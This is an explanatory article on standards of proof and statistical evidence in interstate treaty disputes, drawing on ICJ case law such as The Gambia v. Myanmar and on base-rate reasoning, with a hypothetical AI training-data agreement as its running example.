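# Standards of proof for statistical evidence in disputes between states over treaty compliance

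## What burden of proof, standard of proof and error rate mean

States often accuse one another of breaking agreements on weapons, trade or the environment, and much of the evidence they bring consists of estimates. A laboratory matches the impurities in two chemical samples. Seismologists calculate the size of an underground explosion from its seismic waves. An economist uses regression, a statistical method for separating the effect of one cause from the effects of others, to conclude that a subsidy pushed down world prices. Such evidence always leaves some chance of error, so whoever decides the dispute needs a rule, called the standard of proof, for how convinced they must be before they accept the accusation as fact. International law has no single standard that covers all such disputes.

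An agreement on artificial intelligence would raise the same difficulty. Suppose several states agree not to train AI models on certain data, and one accuses a rival of doing so. The accuser cannot see the rival's training records. It can only query the finished model and apply a membership test, which is a statistical test of whether particular data was used in training. If it planned ahead, it may also have placed canaries in the data, which are randomly chosen markers that it can later test a model for. The test comes out positive, and the rival denies the accusation. How sure must the other states be before they act, and should they be surer before imposing sanctions than before asking for an explanation?

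### Who decides, and what they can do

No international inspectorate for AI models exists, so the precedents come from older fields. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, decides cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind only the parties to the case. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel, usually of three people, examines a complaint that one member's trade measures violate the organisation's agreements. The member states then adopt the panel's report almost automatically unless the loser appeals, and a member that ignores an adopted report may face trade retaliation. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear appeals, so an appeal now leaves the dispute unresolved.

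Inspectorates such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take samples, audit records and report what they find. The OPCW oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty, which has not yet entered into force, runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, but it passes the data to governments and leaves them to judge whether a tremor was a nuclear test.

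Inspectors cannot punish anyone. Their reports go to the governments on the OPCW's Executive Council, the IAEA's Board of Governors and, in the gravest cases, the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. Unlike a judge, who must give reasons for a finding, a delegate on these councils can vote for any reason and need not disclose how convincing she found the evidence.

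### Four legal terms and a quarrel about cod

Suppose a treaty allows each of two neighbouring states to land 1,000 tonnes of cod a year. State A says that state B landed 1,400.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established. A made the claim, so A carries the burden and loses if the tribunal cannot tell at the end what B landed. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) describes this as the general principle in both national and international law, with exceptions, for instance where the other party could obtain the evidence far more easily. That exception would matter in a dispute about training data, because the accused developer holds the records.

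The standard of proof is how convinced the tribunal must be before it treats the 1,400 tonnes as established. If A's evidence makes overfishing somewhat more likely than not, A wins under a low standard and loses under a high one. Kinsch (2009), in *On the Uncertainties Surrounding the Standard of Proof in Proceedings Before International Courts and Tribunals*, treats the choice of standard as more a matter of responsible decision-making under uncertainty than of finding the truth. By the time the tribunal applies the standard, the search for truth has gone as far as it can, and someone has to bear the risk of a mistake.

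Suppose A produces customs records which show that B's traders exported 1,300 tonnes of cod. A has made a prima facie case, meaning that its evidence is enough for the tribunal to find for A on the point if B doesn't answer it. B then has to respond, perhaps by showing that 400 of those tonnes came from a third country. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (Farnelli, 2022) calls this need to produce evidence the evidential burden. The evidential burden has moved to B, but the burden of proof stays with A, so A still loses if B's reply leaves the tribunal unsure.

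Finally, suppose B's fisheries agency has already estimated the catch at 950 tonnes. The tribunal could redo the estimate, or ask only whether the agency used a defensible method and reasoned coherently from it. The standard of review determines how closely a tribunal re-examines a judgement that a state or expert has already made. It can decide a case before the tribunal applies the standard of proof, because a deferential tribunal may let the agency's estimate stand even if it doubts the figure.

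Lawyers do not separate these terms as neatly as the example does. In *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) surveyed American federal judges about what most writers would now call standards of proof. Her questionnaire included two standards of review, and several judges objected that those did not belong on the list.

### The verbal ladder

A tribunal could in theory demand any degree of conviction, from nearly none to nearly total. But as Clermont observed in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, trial courts use three standards of proof, and fact-finding bodies add a weaker fourth.

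The lowest standard is reasonable grounds to believe, which most international fact-finding missions use. It is similar to probable cause in American law, the standard for an arrest or a search, which the US Supreme Court has described as "a reasonable ground for belief of guilt". The next standard is the balance of probabilities, which Americans call the preponderance of the evidence. It requires that the claim be more likely true than false. Kinsch explains that ordinary civil suits use this standard because a mistake in favour of the claimant is no worse than one in favour of the respondent. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard. American courts use it where a mistake would do unusual harm, such as in ending someone's parental rights, though Bills notes that few other common-law countries recognise it as a separate standard.

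Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is the highest standard and puts almost the whole risk of error on the accuser. In a case that four governments brought against Greece over torture in the 1960s, the European Commission of Human Rights defined a reasonable doubt as one "for which reasons can be given drawn from the facts presented". For charges of exceptional gravity, the ICJ uses the term fully conclusive evidence. Farnelli reads this as the criminal standard in different words, and Bills discusses it in a separate chapter.

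The name of a standard does not determine how hard it is to meet, because a court can set a strict standard and be generous about what counts as proof. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but accepts inferences of fact, which are conclusions drawn from indirect evidence, as such proof. In a case about Chechnya that Kinsch cites, the applicants made a prima facie case that Russian servicemen had detained a man, and the government offered no convincing explanation. The Court presumed him dead and held that it had reached this finding beyond reasonable doubt.

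### Putting numbers on the rungs

Scholars usually take the balance of probabilities to mean a probability above 50%. For the criminal standard, Bills reports common estimates of 90 to 95%, with some as high as 98%. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, a study of how jurors understand the phrase, traces the 90% figure to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, convicting is worth the risk once the probability of guilt passes ten in eleven, about 91%. The same reasoning applies to any decision under uncertainty and gives an action threshold, the probability of a violation above which a given response is worth its risks.

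Researchers have also asked judges directly. In 1981 McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in the United States, and 195 filled it in. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers to similar questions from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who were surveyed at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average answers. The last column gives the standard deviation of the later group's answers, which measures how far a typical answer was from the average.

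| Standard of proof | Federal judges, 1981 (McCauliff) | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*) | Standard deviation, 2007–2012 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds (as US "probable cause") | 45.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Balance of probabilities | 56.0% | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | most answers 70–80% | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 |

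The figure for the highest standard looks stable, as an earlier survey by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, published in 1971, produced 8.9 out of 10. The lowest standard is much looser, which is a problem because international missions use it most. McCauliff asked separately about "reasonable cause to believe", the wording nearest to the international phrase "reasonable grounds to believe", and 96 of the 166 judges who answered put it below 50%. If a mission uses the phrase in that sense, it can report reasonable grounds to believe that a state broke a treaty while thinking it more likely that the state did not. Some missions probably mean more than this. Bills cites a 1982 study which found that most human-rights fact-finders used a standard close to the balance of probabilities.

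These figures are only approximate. The later sample was a convenience sample, and all the judges were American and had domestic cases in mind. Some also gave odd percentages. Twenty-one of McCauliff's judges set proof beyond reasonable doubt at 100%, but the federal judge Jack Weinstein pointed out that no court could convict anyone at that level. Ten put "more probable than not" below 50%, although the phrase means more than 50%.

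An older dispute is whether to express standards of proof as numbers at all. The law professor Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that a court which tells jurors to convict at 95% announces how many innocent people it is willing to convict, and so weakens the standard it meant to clarify. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, DC, overturned a robbery finding because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, which the court judged too low, relying on the Simon and Mahan survey. The dissenting judge called quantifying the standard "a search for fool's gold". The experimental evidence favours numbers, at least where the aim is to make people apply different standards differently. According to the research review *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, mock jurors found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose when its definition gave a probability,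 but not when the definition was purely verbal.

International bodies have mostly declined to express standards of proof as numbers. Farnelli points out that the ICJ's Statute and Rules do not mention the standard of proof. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has defended the lack of a rigid rule as an advantage. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted proof beyond reasonable doubt as "a high degree of probability", short of certainty, but gave no number.

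One reason is that judges are trained in different national systems. Courts in France and Germany expect a judge to be personally convinced in an ordinary civil suit, whereas an English judge needs only to think the claim more probable than not, so there is no shared national rule to borrow. Kinsch quotes a 1994 handbook on the European Court of Justice whose author found it plausible that each judge had at one time applied the standard of the country that trained him. Kinsch objects that a standard which varies at a tribunal's unfettered discretion is not a standard. Rüdiger Wolfrum, writing as a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, accepted that such tribunals have some discretion but thought justice required them to state their criterion and apply it equally. The surveys suggest that a purely verbal criterion would not fully ensure equal application, since the American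 judges were given the same phrases and still disagreed about the lower standards.

### What an error rate measures

Inspectors and statisticians use numbers that describe how a test performs, not how strong the proof must be. The false-positive rate, which nuclear safeguards inspectors call the false-alarm probability, is how often a test indicates a violation when there is none. The detection probability is how often it indicates a violation when there is one. A careful tester can estimate both in advance from cases where the answer is known, for example by running a membership test on models whose training data she chose herself.

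A court or council needs to know the probability that this state broke the agreement, given the test result and everything else known, and neither figure provides it. Legal standards of proof also refer to this probability. A judge who equates proof beyond reasonable doubt with 90% means a 90% probability that the accusation is true.

A membership test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 1% of compliant developers. The council is asking how often a flagged developer has in fact committed a violation. The false-positive rate alone does not answer that question, so a positive result does not make the accusation 99% certain.

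If the developers of a thousand models have all kept to the agreement, a test with a 1% false positive rate will flag about ten of the models, all of them wrongly. If the developers have all cheated, every flag will be correct, although the test and its false positive rate are the same. Real cases fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends largely on how likely a violation was before anyone ran the test. If a developer had no motive and no access to the data, that probability is low, and a single positive result may not raise it above 50%. The same result could be close to decisive against a developer whom satellite images or a defector already implicate.

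The detection probability also matters, though accusers are less inclined to mention it. A test that flags one in a hundred innocent developers and two in a hundred guilty ones has a low false-positive rate but is nearly useless, because a positive result only doubles the odds of a violation. A negative result offers almost no reassurance, because the test misses 98 of every 100 violators.

The number of tests the accuser ran also matters. Someone who tests a hundred innocent models at a 1% false-positive rate should expect about one hit. If she publishes only that hit, her audience has no way to discount it for the other ninety-nine tests. A state that receives such an accusation therefore has good reason to ask what else the accuser tested, and whether she fixed the test and its threshold before she looked at the model.

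## How certain the International Court of Justice requires a claim to be

The ICJ's Statute and Rules do not set a standard of proof, so lawyers have to work it out from the judgments. The Court has repeatedly required stronger evidence for graver charges, and has let a state prove more of its case by inference when its opponent holds evidence the state cannot reach. Both ideas go back to the first dispute between states that the Court decided.

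### From Corfu Channel to Oil Platforms

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than forty sailors died. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer whose testimony was partly secondhand. In its 1949 judgment (p. 17), the Court found the charge unproven because an accusation of such exceptional gravity required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

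Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them, and should have warned shipping. The Court said on page 18 that Albania's control of its own waters, by itself, "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". But because that control made direct proof hard for Britain to get, Britain was entitled to "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court found that Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts who visited the coast reported that lookouts would have noticed ships laying mines. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible.

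In Oil Platforms (2003) the Court weighed evidence of matching serial numbers without naming a standard of proof. The US Navy had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, and the United States claimed self-defence because a missile had hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine had damaged a US warship. Iran sued, and the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine. Its main evidence on the mine was that other mines moored in the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf (para. 71). It found the evidence about the missile insufficient (para. 61).

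Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had not said what evidence would have been sufficient. She accepted that judges agree that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be" in the evidence, but wrote in paragraph 33 of her separate opinion that states had little else to guide them on what would satisfy the Court. Judge Thomas Buergenthal made the same complaint. The Court's silence may have affected the result, since evidence that a court calls highly suggestive would often be enough on the balance of probabilities.

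### The genocide standard in Bosnia and Croatia

The Court was more explicit in Bosnia v. Serbia (2007). Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because it was alleging the breach of a treaty, not prosecuting a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court required "evidence that is fully conclusive" for charges of exceptional gravity and said that it had to be "fully convinced" that genocide had taken place (para. 209, citing Corfu Channel, p. 17). For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" (para. 210).

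Intent was harder to prove. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a group is genocide only if the killer means to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Governments rarely put such an aim in writing, so the accuser usually has to infer it from what soldiers did. In Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), paragraph 373, the Court accepted a pattern of conduct as evidence only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". Taken literally, this standard would exclude every pattern, because someone can always imagine another explanation. In Croatia v. Serbia (2015), paragraph 148, the Court explained that only reasonable alternative explanations count. Lawyers call the result the "only reasonable inference" test.

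In the Bosnian case the Court found genocide only at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Bosnian Serb army carried out the killings there, and the Court did not attribute them to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent them and for not helping to punish the killers. In the Croatian case it found that both sides had committed serious crimes but that neither had proved the other's genocidal intent, so it dismissed the claim and the counter-claim.

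*Intervening to Make an Inference* (Blanchard, 2026) reports that critics have long said the Court applies the test too strictly. Many states have intervened in later cases to ask for something less restrictive. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) separates three questions that are often confused in this debate: how convinced the Court must be, what it may infer from conduct, and whether "intent" means purpose or only knowledge of the consequences. The first two are closely linked, because a court can hardly call itself fully convinced of a guilty explanation while a reasonable innocent one remains. But a court can keep the wording of both standards and become more willing to call an alternative explanation unreasonable. The judges in The Gambia v. Myanmar were divided over that possibility.

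### The Gambia v. Myanmar: the standard the Court kept

In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked at least 30 security posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State. The army responded with what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the Court later accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. The Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to the events, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the Court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide.

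In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026, para. 80), the ICJ reaffirmed that genocide must be proved by fully conclusive evidence. The parties had taken similar positions on this. Myanmar's counsel said that the standard was in effect proof beyond reasonable doubt and that The Gambia accepted a higher standard in principle (speech reproduced in moigovnews, 2026). The Gambia's counsel, Philippe Sands, asked only whether the judges were "fully convinced", according to Courthouse News.

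Judge Hilary Charlesworth invited the Court to take a different approach. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026) describes how she and Judge Hmoud had already asked the parties, at the January hearings, about the difference between the responsibility of a state and the guilt of an individual. The difference matters because the criminal standard protects people from wrongful imprisonment, and the ICJ does not imprison anyone. In such cases, it orders states to stop the violation, make amends and change their laws. Bosnia had relied on much the same distinction in 2007, without success.

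She also regarded the highest standard as applying only to genocide. If so, genocide is harder to prove than crimes against humanity that may be just as terrible, and the Court ought to explain why. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues instead that the Court has never confined this standard to genocide, and that existing case law would also apply it to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Like Farnelli, he finds it practically indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The majority kept the link between the gravity of a charge and the certainty it requires, which leaves open what standard other grave charges must meet.

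### Reports written to a different standard

The Gambia had no earlier criminal judgments to build on in its case against Myanmar. In the Bosnian case, the Court had relied heavily on the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had heard witnesses and convicted individuals. For Myanmar, the Court had reports from two UN bodies, neither of which was a court. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission reported what it had reasonable grounds to believe, the standard that the OPCW's investigators also use. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar gathers evidence for possible criminal trials and works towards proof beyond reasonable doubt.

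At the hearings Myanmar argued that a report does not deserve weight merely because the UN produced it, and that the Court should ask about its sources, method, quality and access (Adnan, *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ*). The Gambia replied that in 2007 the Court had given "considerable authority" to the UN Secretary-General's report on Srebrenica because its sources were comprehensive and its authors independent.

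In paragraphs 97 to 120, the Court assessed the two bodies using, in substance, the tests Myanmar had proposed, but did not reach the result Myanmar wanted. The judges thought the Fact-Finding Mission's lower standard called for some caution, but found its method rigorous and its reports on the whole more credible than similar sources they had used before. They gave considerable weight to the Investigative Mechanism's material. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), they gave no weight to either body's legal conclusions and reached their own.

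"Reasonable grounds to believe" is the minimum a mission needs before it reports an event, and its evidence for a particular massacre may be much stronger. A court that can see how the mission worked can reassess that evidence and compare it with satellite images and witness testimony. But if a mission's report and a witness statement both rely on the same few survivors, they corroborate each other less than they appear to. The Court would have to check where each account came from. The Akin law firm notes that in an earlier case the Court was cautious about single-source evidence and evidence prepared for litigation.

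### Nine votes to six

The judges had no document in which Myanmar's leaders ordered the destruction of the Rohingya, so the case turned on inference. In paragraphs 390 to 437 the majority examined four groups of facts:

- the background of discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement;
- the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, and the settlement of other people on the land;
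- sexual violence and attacks on children, which struck at the group's foundations;
- the systematic nature and scale of the violence.

Myanmar wanted the Court to identify a uniform pattern of conduct before it inferred anything. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court rejected that requirement and weighed the facts together. Acts that are not themselves genocidal under the Convention, such as expelling people from their homes, could therefore help show the purpose behind the killings.

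The majority then applied the "only reasonable inference" test in paragraphs 438 to 468, after holding that an army can intend both to defeat rebels and to destroy the population they come from. If any proven military aim defeated a charge of genocide, a government fighting a real insurgency could never be found responsible. The test is whether some reasonable explanation of the conduct leaves out the intent to destroy.

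Myanmar offered three explanations, and the majority rejected each:

- Counter-insurgency did not explain the executions, the widespread rape, the targeting of babies or the methodical burning of villages. The Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, called these "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", as The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026) reports.
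- Punishing the population for the rebels' attacks could not account for the scale and methods of the violence, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).
- Forcing the Rohingya out also fell short. The Court had found that soldiers systematically shot at people who were already fleeing, and Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* argues that a policy of expulsion does not explain this.

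In paragraph 468 the majority declared itself fully convinced.

Six judges dissented jointly. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports that they had no doubt Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what happened. They also accused the majority of weakening the standard of proof by accumulating contextual material.

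The objection about context is partly right, because a fact helps to distinguish two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other does. Hate speech, discriminatory laws and burned villages are about as likely when a government wants to drive a minority out as when it wants to destroy it, so even many such facts do little to show which aim it had. Shooting at fleeing families and killing infants do more to distinguish the two aims, because people who are leaving are already doing what an expelling army wants. The disagreement is therefore about whether an army that wanted only to terrorise a population into leaving, and to punish it, would plausibly have gone that far. The majority thought it would not. Careful judges can differ on that question, and no formula for the standard of proof can settle it.

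The majority did not find it proven that Myanmar had deliberately imposed living conditions meant to destroy the group, and it rejected The Gambia's claim of direct and public incitement by 14 votes to one. Even so, Milanovic sees some validity in the complaint that the majority kept the old formulas but applied them more loosely. In EJIL: Talk!, he describes the assessment of evidence as substantially more flexible than before, though legitimate on the whole. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany (2026) are more critical. They write that the new approach in *Gambia v. Myanmar* makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, which will not necessarily strengthen the protection against genocide.

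The nine-to-six vote was enough because the Court's Statute requires only a simple majority for any decision, including one that needs fully conclusive evidence. The standard governs what each judge must believe before voting yes, but the judges do not have to be unanimous. The six in the minority had studied the same record and found a reasonable alternative.

The same judgment applied lower thresholds to less serious matters. A state must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide. Proving that a state failed to prevent or punish genocide requires the high level of certainty from paragraph 210 of the Bosnian case. Only a finding that the state itself committed genocide or a related act, such as incitement, requires fully conclusive evidence. The Court ordered Myanmar to prosecute suspects where warranted, let the Rohingya return safely, and report within two years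 on restitution and proposed compensation. The Court cannot enforce these orders. According to Mint's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, The Gambia may go to the UN Security Council if Myanmar does not comply, and the Council can decide on measures but does not have to.

### When the accused state holds the evidence

Myanmar controlled the villages, the military records and the soldiers, and it refused UN investigators access. In paragraphs 128 to 131 the Court returned to the rule from Corfu Channel and allowed itself to draw inferences of fact more freely, because Myanmar controlled relevant information, had kept investigators out or had failed to properly investigate matters within its own knowledge. Aceris Law adds that the Court confined the rule to matters largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge and did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide.

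The Court first asks whether the accused state holds the missing evidence. If it does, the Court does not hold the gap against the accuser, which could not have obtained the documents itself. The Court may then draw reasonable conclusions from the surrounding facts, including the accused state's refusal to produce the evidence. The accuser still loses unless these conclusions and the rest of the evidence together leave the Court fully convinced.

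The cod dispute from the previous section shows why the rule does not change the standard of proof. Suppose the tribunal requires 91% certainty, and A's evidence makes it 75% certain that B overfished. B then refuses to show its port records. Suppose also that states that have overfished refuse 80% of the time, while honest states refuse 40% of the time because they dislike foreign inspectors. Since a state that has overfished is twice as likely to refuse, the refusal doubles the odds that B overfished from 3:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. A still loses because this is below 91%.

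If honest states refused only 20% of the time and cheating states 90%, the odds would rise to 13.5 to one, or about 93%, and A would win. A has to reach 91% in both versions, but a refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states refuse less often. The ICJ does not do this calculation, but a tribunal that ignores how often honest states refuse can easily read too much into secrecy. An accuser in a dispute over training data would face the same difficulty, since an honest developer also has commercial reasons to keep its records private.

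In earlier cases the Court was reluctant to act when a state withheld evidence. In Corfu Channel, Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to produce orders that might have shown whether its warships had passed through the strait for an innocent purpose. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, the body that controlled the army. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text, but the Court declined, noting in paragraph 206 that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN tribunal's records. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh dissented on this point, because the minutes might have clarified Serbia's intent and its control over the Bosnian Serb forces. The Gambia had no comparable archive in its case against Myanmar, which is a reason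 to treat the two cases differently.

A state does not lose by default if it stays away from the proceedings. The United States had withdrawn from Nicaragua v. United States (1986), but the Court said in paragraph 29 that it still needed "the same degree of certainty as in any other case". According to an analysis of the Myanmar case in Just Security, a claimant that brings no evidence must lose, but if the respondent brings none, the Court still examines the claimant's evidence and may find it insufficient.

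The Court has gone further in one narrow setting and eased the burden of proof itself. In a 2010 judgment about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled, it held that Guinea did not have to prove that officials had failed to tell him his rights, because a public authority can normally show that it followed its procedures by producing the paperwork. In the case against Myanmar, the Court left the burden with The Gambia throughout.

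### Whether the standard varies predictably

The principle that graver charges need stronger proof is now well established, but the Court has described the required proof in different ways, which the table lists.

| Judgment | Charge | How the Court described the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel (1949), p. 17 | Yugoslavia laid mines | "a degree of certainty" not reached |
| Corfu Channel (1949), p. 18 | Albania knew of the mines | "no room for reasonable doubt" |
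| Nicaragua (1986), para. 29 | Unlawful use of force, among others | "convincing evidence" |
| Oil Platforms (2003), paras. 61, 71 | Iran attacked American ships | "not sufficient"; "not conclusive" |
| Bosnia (2007), para. 209 | Genocide | "fully conclusive" |
| Bosnia (2007), para. 210 | Failure to prevent or punish genocide | "a high level of certainty" |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar (2026), para. 80 | Genocide | "fully conclusive" |

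The two genocide rows match, although they are nineteen years apart. The rows on the use of force vary much more, even though an unlawful attack on another state is plainly a grave charge. In *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* (2009), James Green criticised the Court for failing to set a clear standard and apply it consistently. Varied wording does not prove that the judges demanded different degrees of certainty, since they may have been equally convinced when they used different phrases. Testing whether their demands differed would require comparable cases with different charges, and the Court decides too few disputes for a reliable comparison.

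The Court has published no list of the charges it regards as exceptionally grave, and for a state preparing a case this vagueness matters more than the wording of the standard. The specialists Charlesworth and Milanovic disagree about whether crimes against humanity qualify. A state that accused another of breaking an arms agreement would have to guess whether the Court would treat its charge as exceptionally grave.

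The argument for varying the standard is that some mistakes are worse than others. Wrongly finding that a state committed genocide is worse than wrongly finding that it broke a fishing quota, so the Court should be more certain before it finds genocide. But a graver charge also makes the opposite mistake worse. If the Court wrongly clears a state of genocide, the victims lose their remedy and the state may feel free to continue. Under an action threshold, a graver charge justifies a higher standard only if it makes a false finding worse by a larger factor than it makes a missed violation worse. The Court has never explained why it assumes this. The assumption is easier to defend where a finding could license force or heavy sanctions than where it leads to an order to investigate and change the law.

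## How the International Court of Justice treats experts, surveys and estimates

In The Gambia v. Myanmar, the judges could use ordinary judgement about why soldiers act as they do. Ordinary judgement helps them less when a claim depends on the phosphorus in a river, or on a death toll estimated from interviews with refugees. The ICJ's judges are lawyers, so they need someone to explain such evidence to them.

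An expert can reach the Court in three ways. A state can put a scientist on its legal team to address the judges as counsel. It can instead call the scientist as an expert, who makes a solemn declaration and answers questions from the other side and the judges. Or the Court can appoint its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute, as it did in the Corfu Channel case when it sent naval officers to the Albanian coast.

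### Scientists on the legal team

In 2006 Argentina complained that two pulp mills authorised by Uruguay would pollute the river between the two countries, in breach of a 1975 treaty. One company moved its project elsewhere, but the other mill opened in 2007. By the time of the hearings, both states had large files of water measurements. Argentina blamed phosphorus from the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009, while Uruguay replied that the river already carried plenty of phosphorus from other sources. Several of the scientists who had worked on the data presented it as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them.

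In Pulp Mills (2010), the Court said that experts who had appeared as counsel would have been more useful as expert witnesses (para. 167). It declined to discuss the general merits of the two sides' studies (para. 168) and decided the scientific questions by comparing the measurements itself. It held that Argentina had not established that the Orion (Botnia) mill caused the algal bloom (para. 250), and it saw "no conclusive evidence" that the mill's discharges had harmed the river (para. 265). It found Uruguay in breach only of its duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mills.

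Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented jointly because they thought the Court could not properly assess the parties' scientific evidence alone. Two sets of river samples may differ because the teams worked in different seasons or at different distances from the outfall, and a lawyer has no good way of telling which differences matter. The two judges wanted the Court to appoint experts or to have the parties' experts cross-examined, and pointed to WTO panels, which routinely consult scientists. They also objected to the Court's past habit of taking technical advice in private from what they called "experts fantômes" (phantom experts), since the parties cannot answer advice they never see.

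The Court's standard of proof is also unclear. Judge Christopher Greenwood wrote separately that Argentina needed to satisfy only the balance of probabilities, because pollution is not a charge of exceptional gravity. The majority's phrase "no conclusive evidence" sounds more demanding, but the majority did not name a standard.

States have since called more of their scientists as experts. At the Myanmar hearings in January 2026, for example, the Court heard three witnesses and one expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to the Investigative Mechanism's page *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. In a case about whaling, cross-examination changed how the Court handled numbers more than it did in any other case.

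### How many whales does a study need?

The International Whaling Commission has suspended commercial whaling since 1986, but the whaling convention of 1946 lets a state license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception for JARPA II, a programme that began in 2005 and aimed to kill 850 Antarctic minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. An earlier programme, JARPA, started at 300 minke whales a year and later took 400, according to judgment extracts in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2015), a case report in a Portuguese law journal. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

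Under its standard of review, the Court asked whether JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to the programme's stated objectives (para. 67), not whether the programme was good science. It looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for the permits (para. 68).

Japan's scientists first listed what they wanted to measure, such as the age at which minke whales mature, the share of females that are pregnant, and blubber thickness. For each item, they calculated how many whales they would need to detect a change of a given size with a given confidence. They then chose one annual total for all the items.

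This method uses ordinary statistics, but the result depends heavily on choices that must be made on other grounds. To detect a change half as large, a researcher needs about four times as many whales. The length of the study matters even more. If she takes the same number of whales every year and fits a straight line to the results, a six-year study needs about eight times as many whales a year as a twelve-year study to detect the same annual change, and about four times as many in all. Japan used six years for minke whales and twelve for the two larger species. One of its aims was to model competition between the species, which requires comparable data on each. The headnote to the International Court of Justice's judgment (2014) records the Court's finding that Japan had not explained how the different periods fitted its objectives.

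Australia called two experts, the mathematical biologist Marc Mangel and the marine scientist Nick Gales, and Japan called the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe. All three gave written statements before counsel questioned them. Mangel said that JARPA II collected data but was not a programme for scientific research. Walløe defended the value of the research, but he conceded that Japanese scientists had not always given "completely transparent and clear explanations" of their sample sizes, and he had the impression that funding had influenced them (para. 159). This hurt Japan's case more than anything Mangel said, because it came from Japan's own expert. The Court noted that the experts called by each party agreed that Japan's method of setting the minke sample size lacked transparency (para. 225).

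The Court criticised Japan's targets of fifty fin whales and fifty humpbacks a year because, by Japan's own calculations, they were too small to supply the information the programme needed. For minke whales, some evidence suggested that a far smaller catch would have been enough, and Japan did not explain why it had not adjusted the programme. Japan could have answered these seemingly contradictory criticisms by showing how it had weighed precision against the number of whales killed. Lancaster University (2014) quotes the Court's requirement, in paragraph 195, that the evidence should "allow one to understand why that sample size is reasonable" compared with smaller ones.

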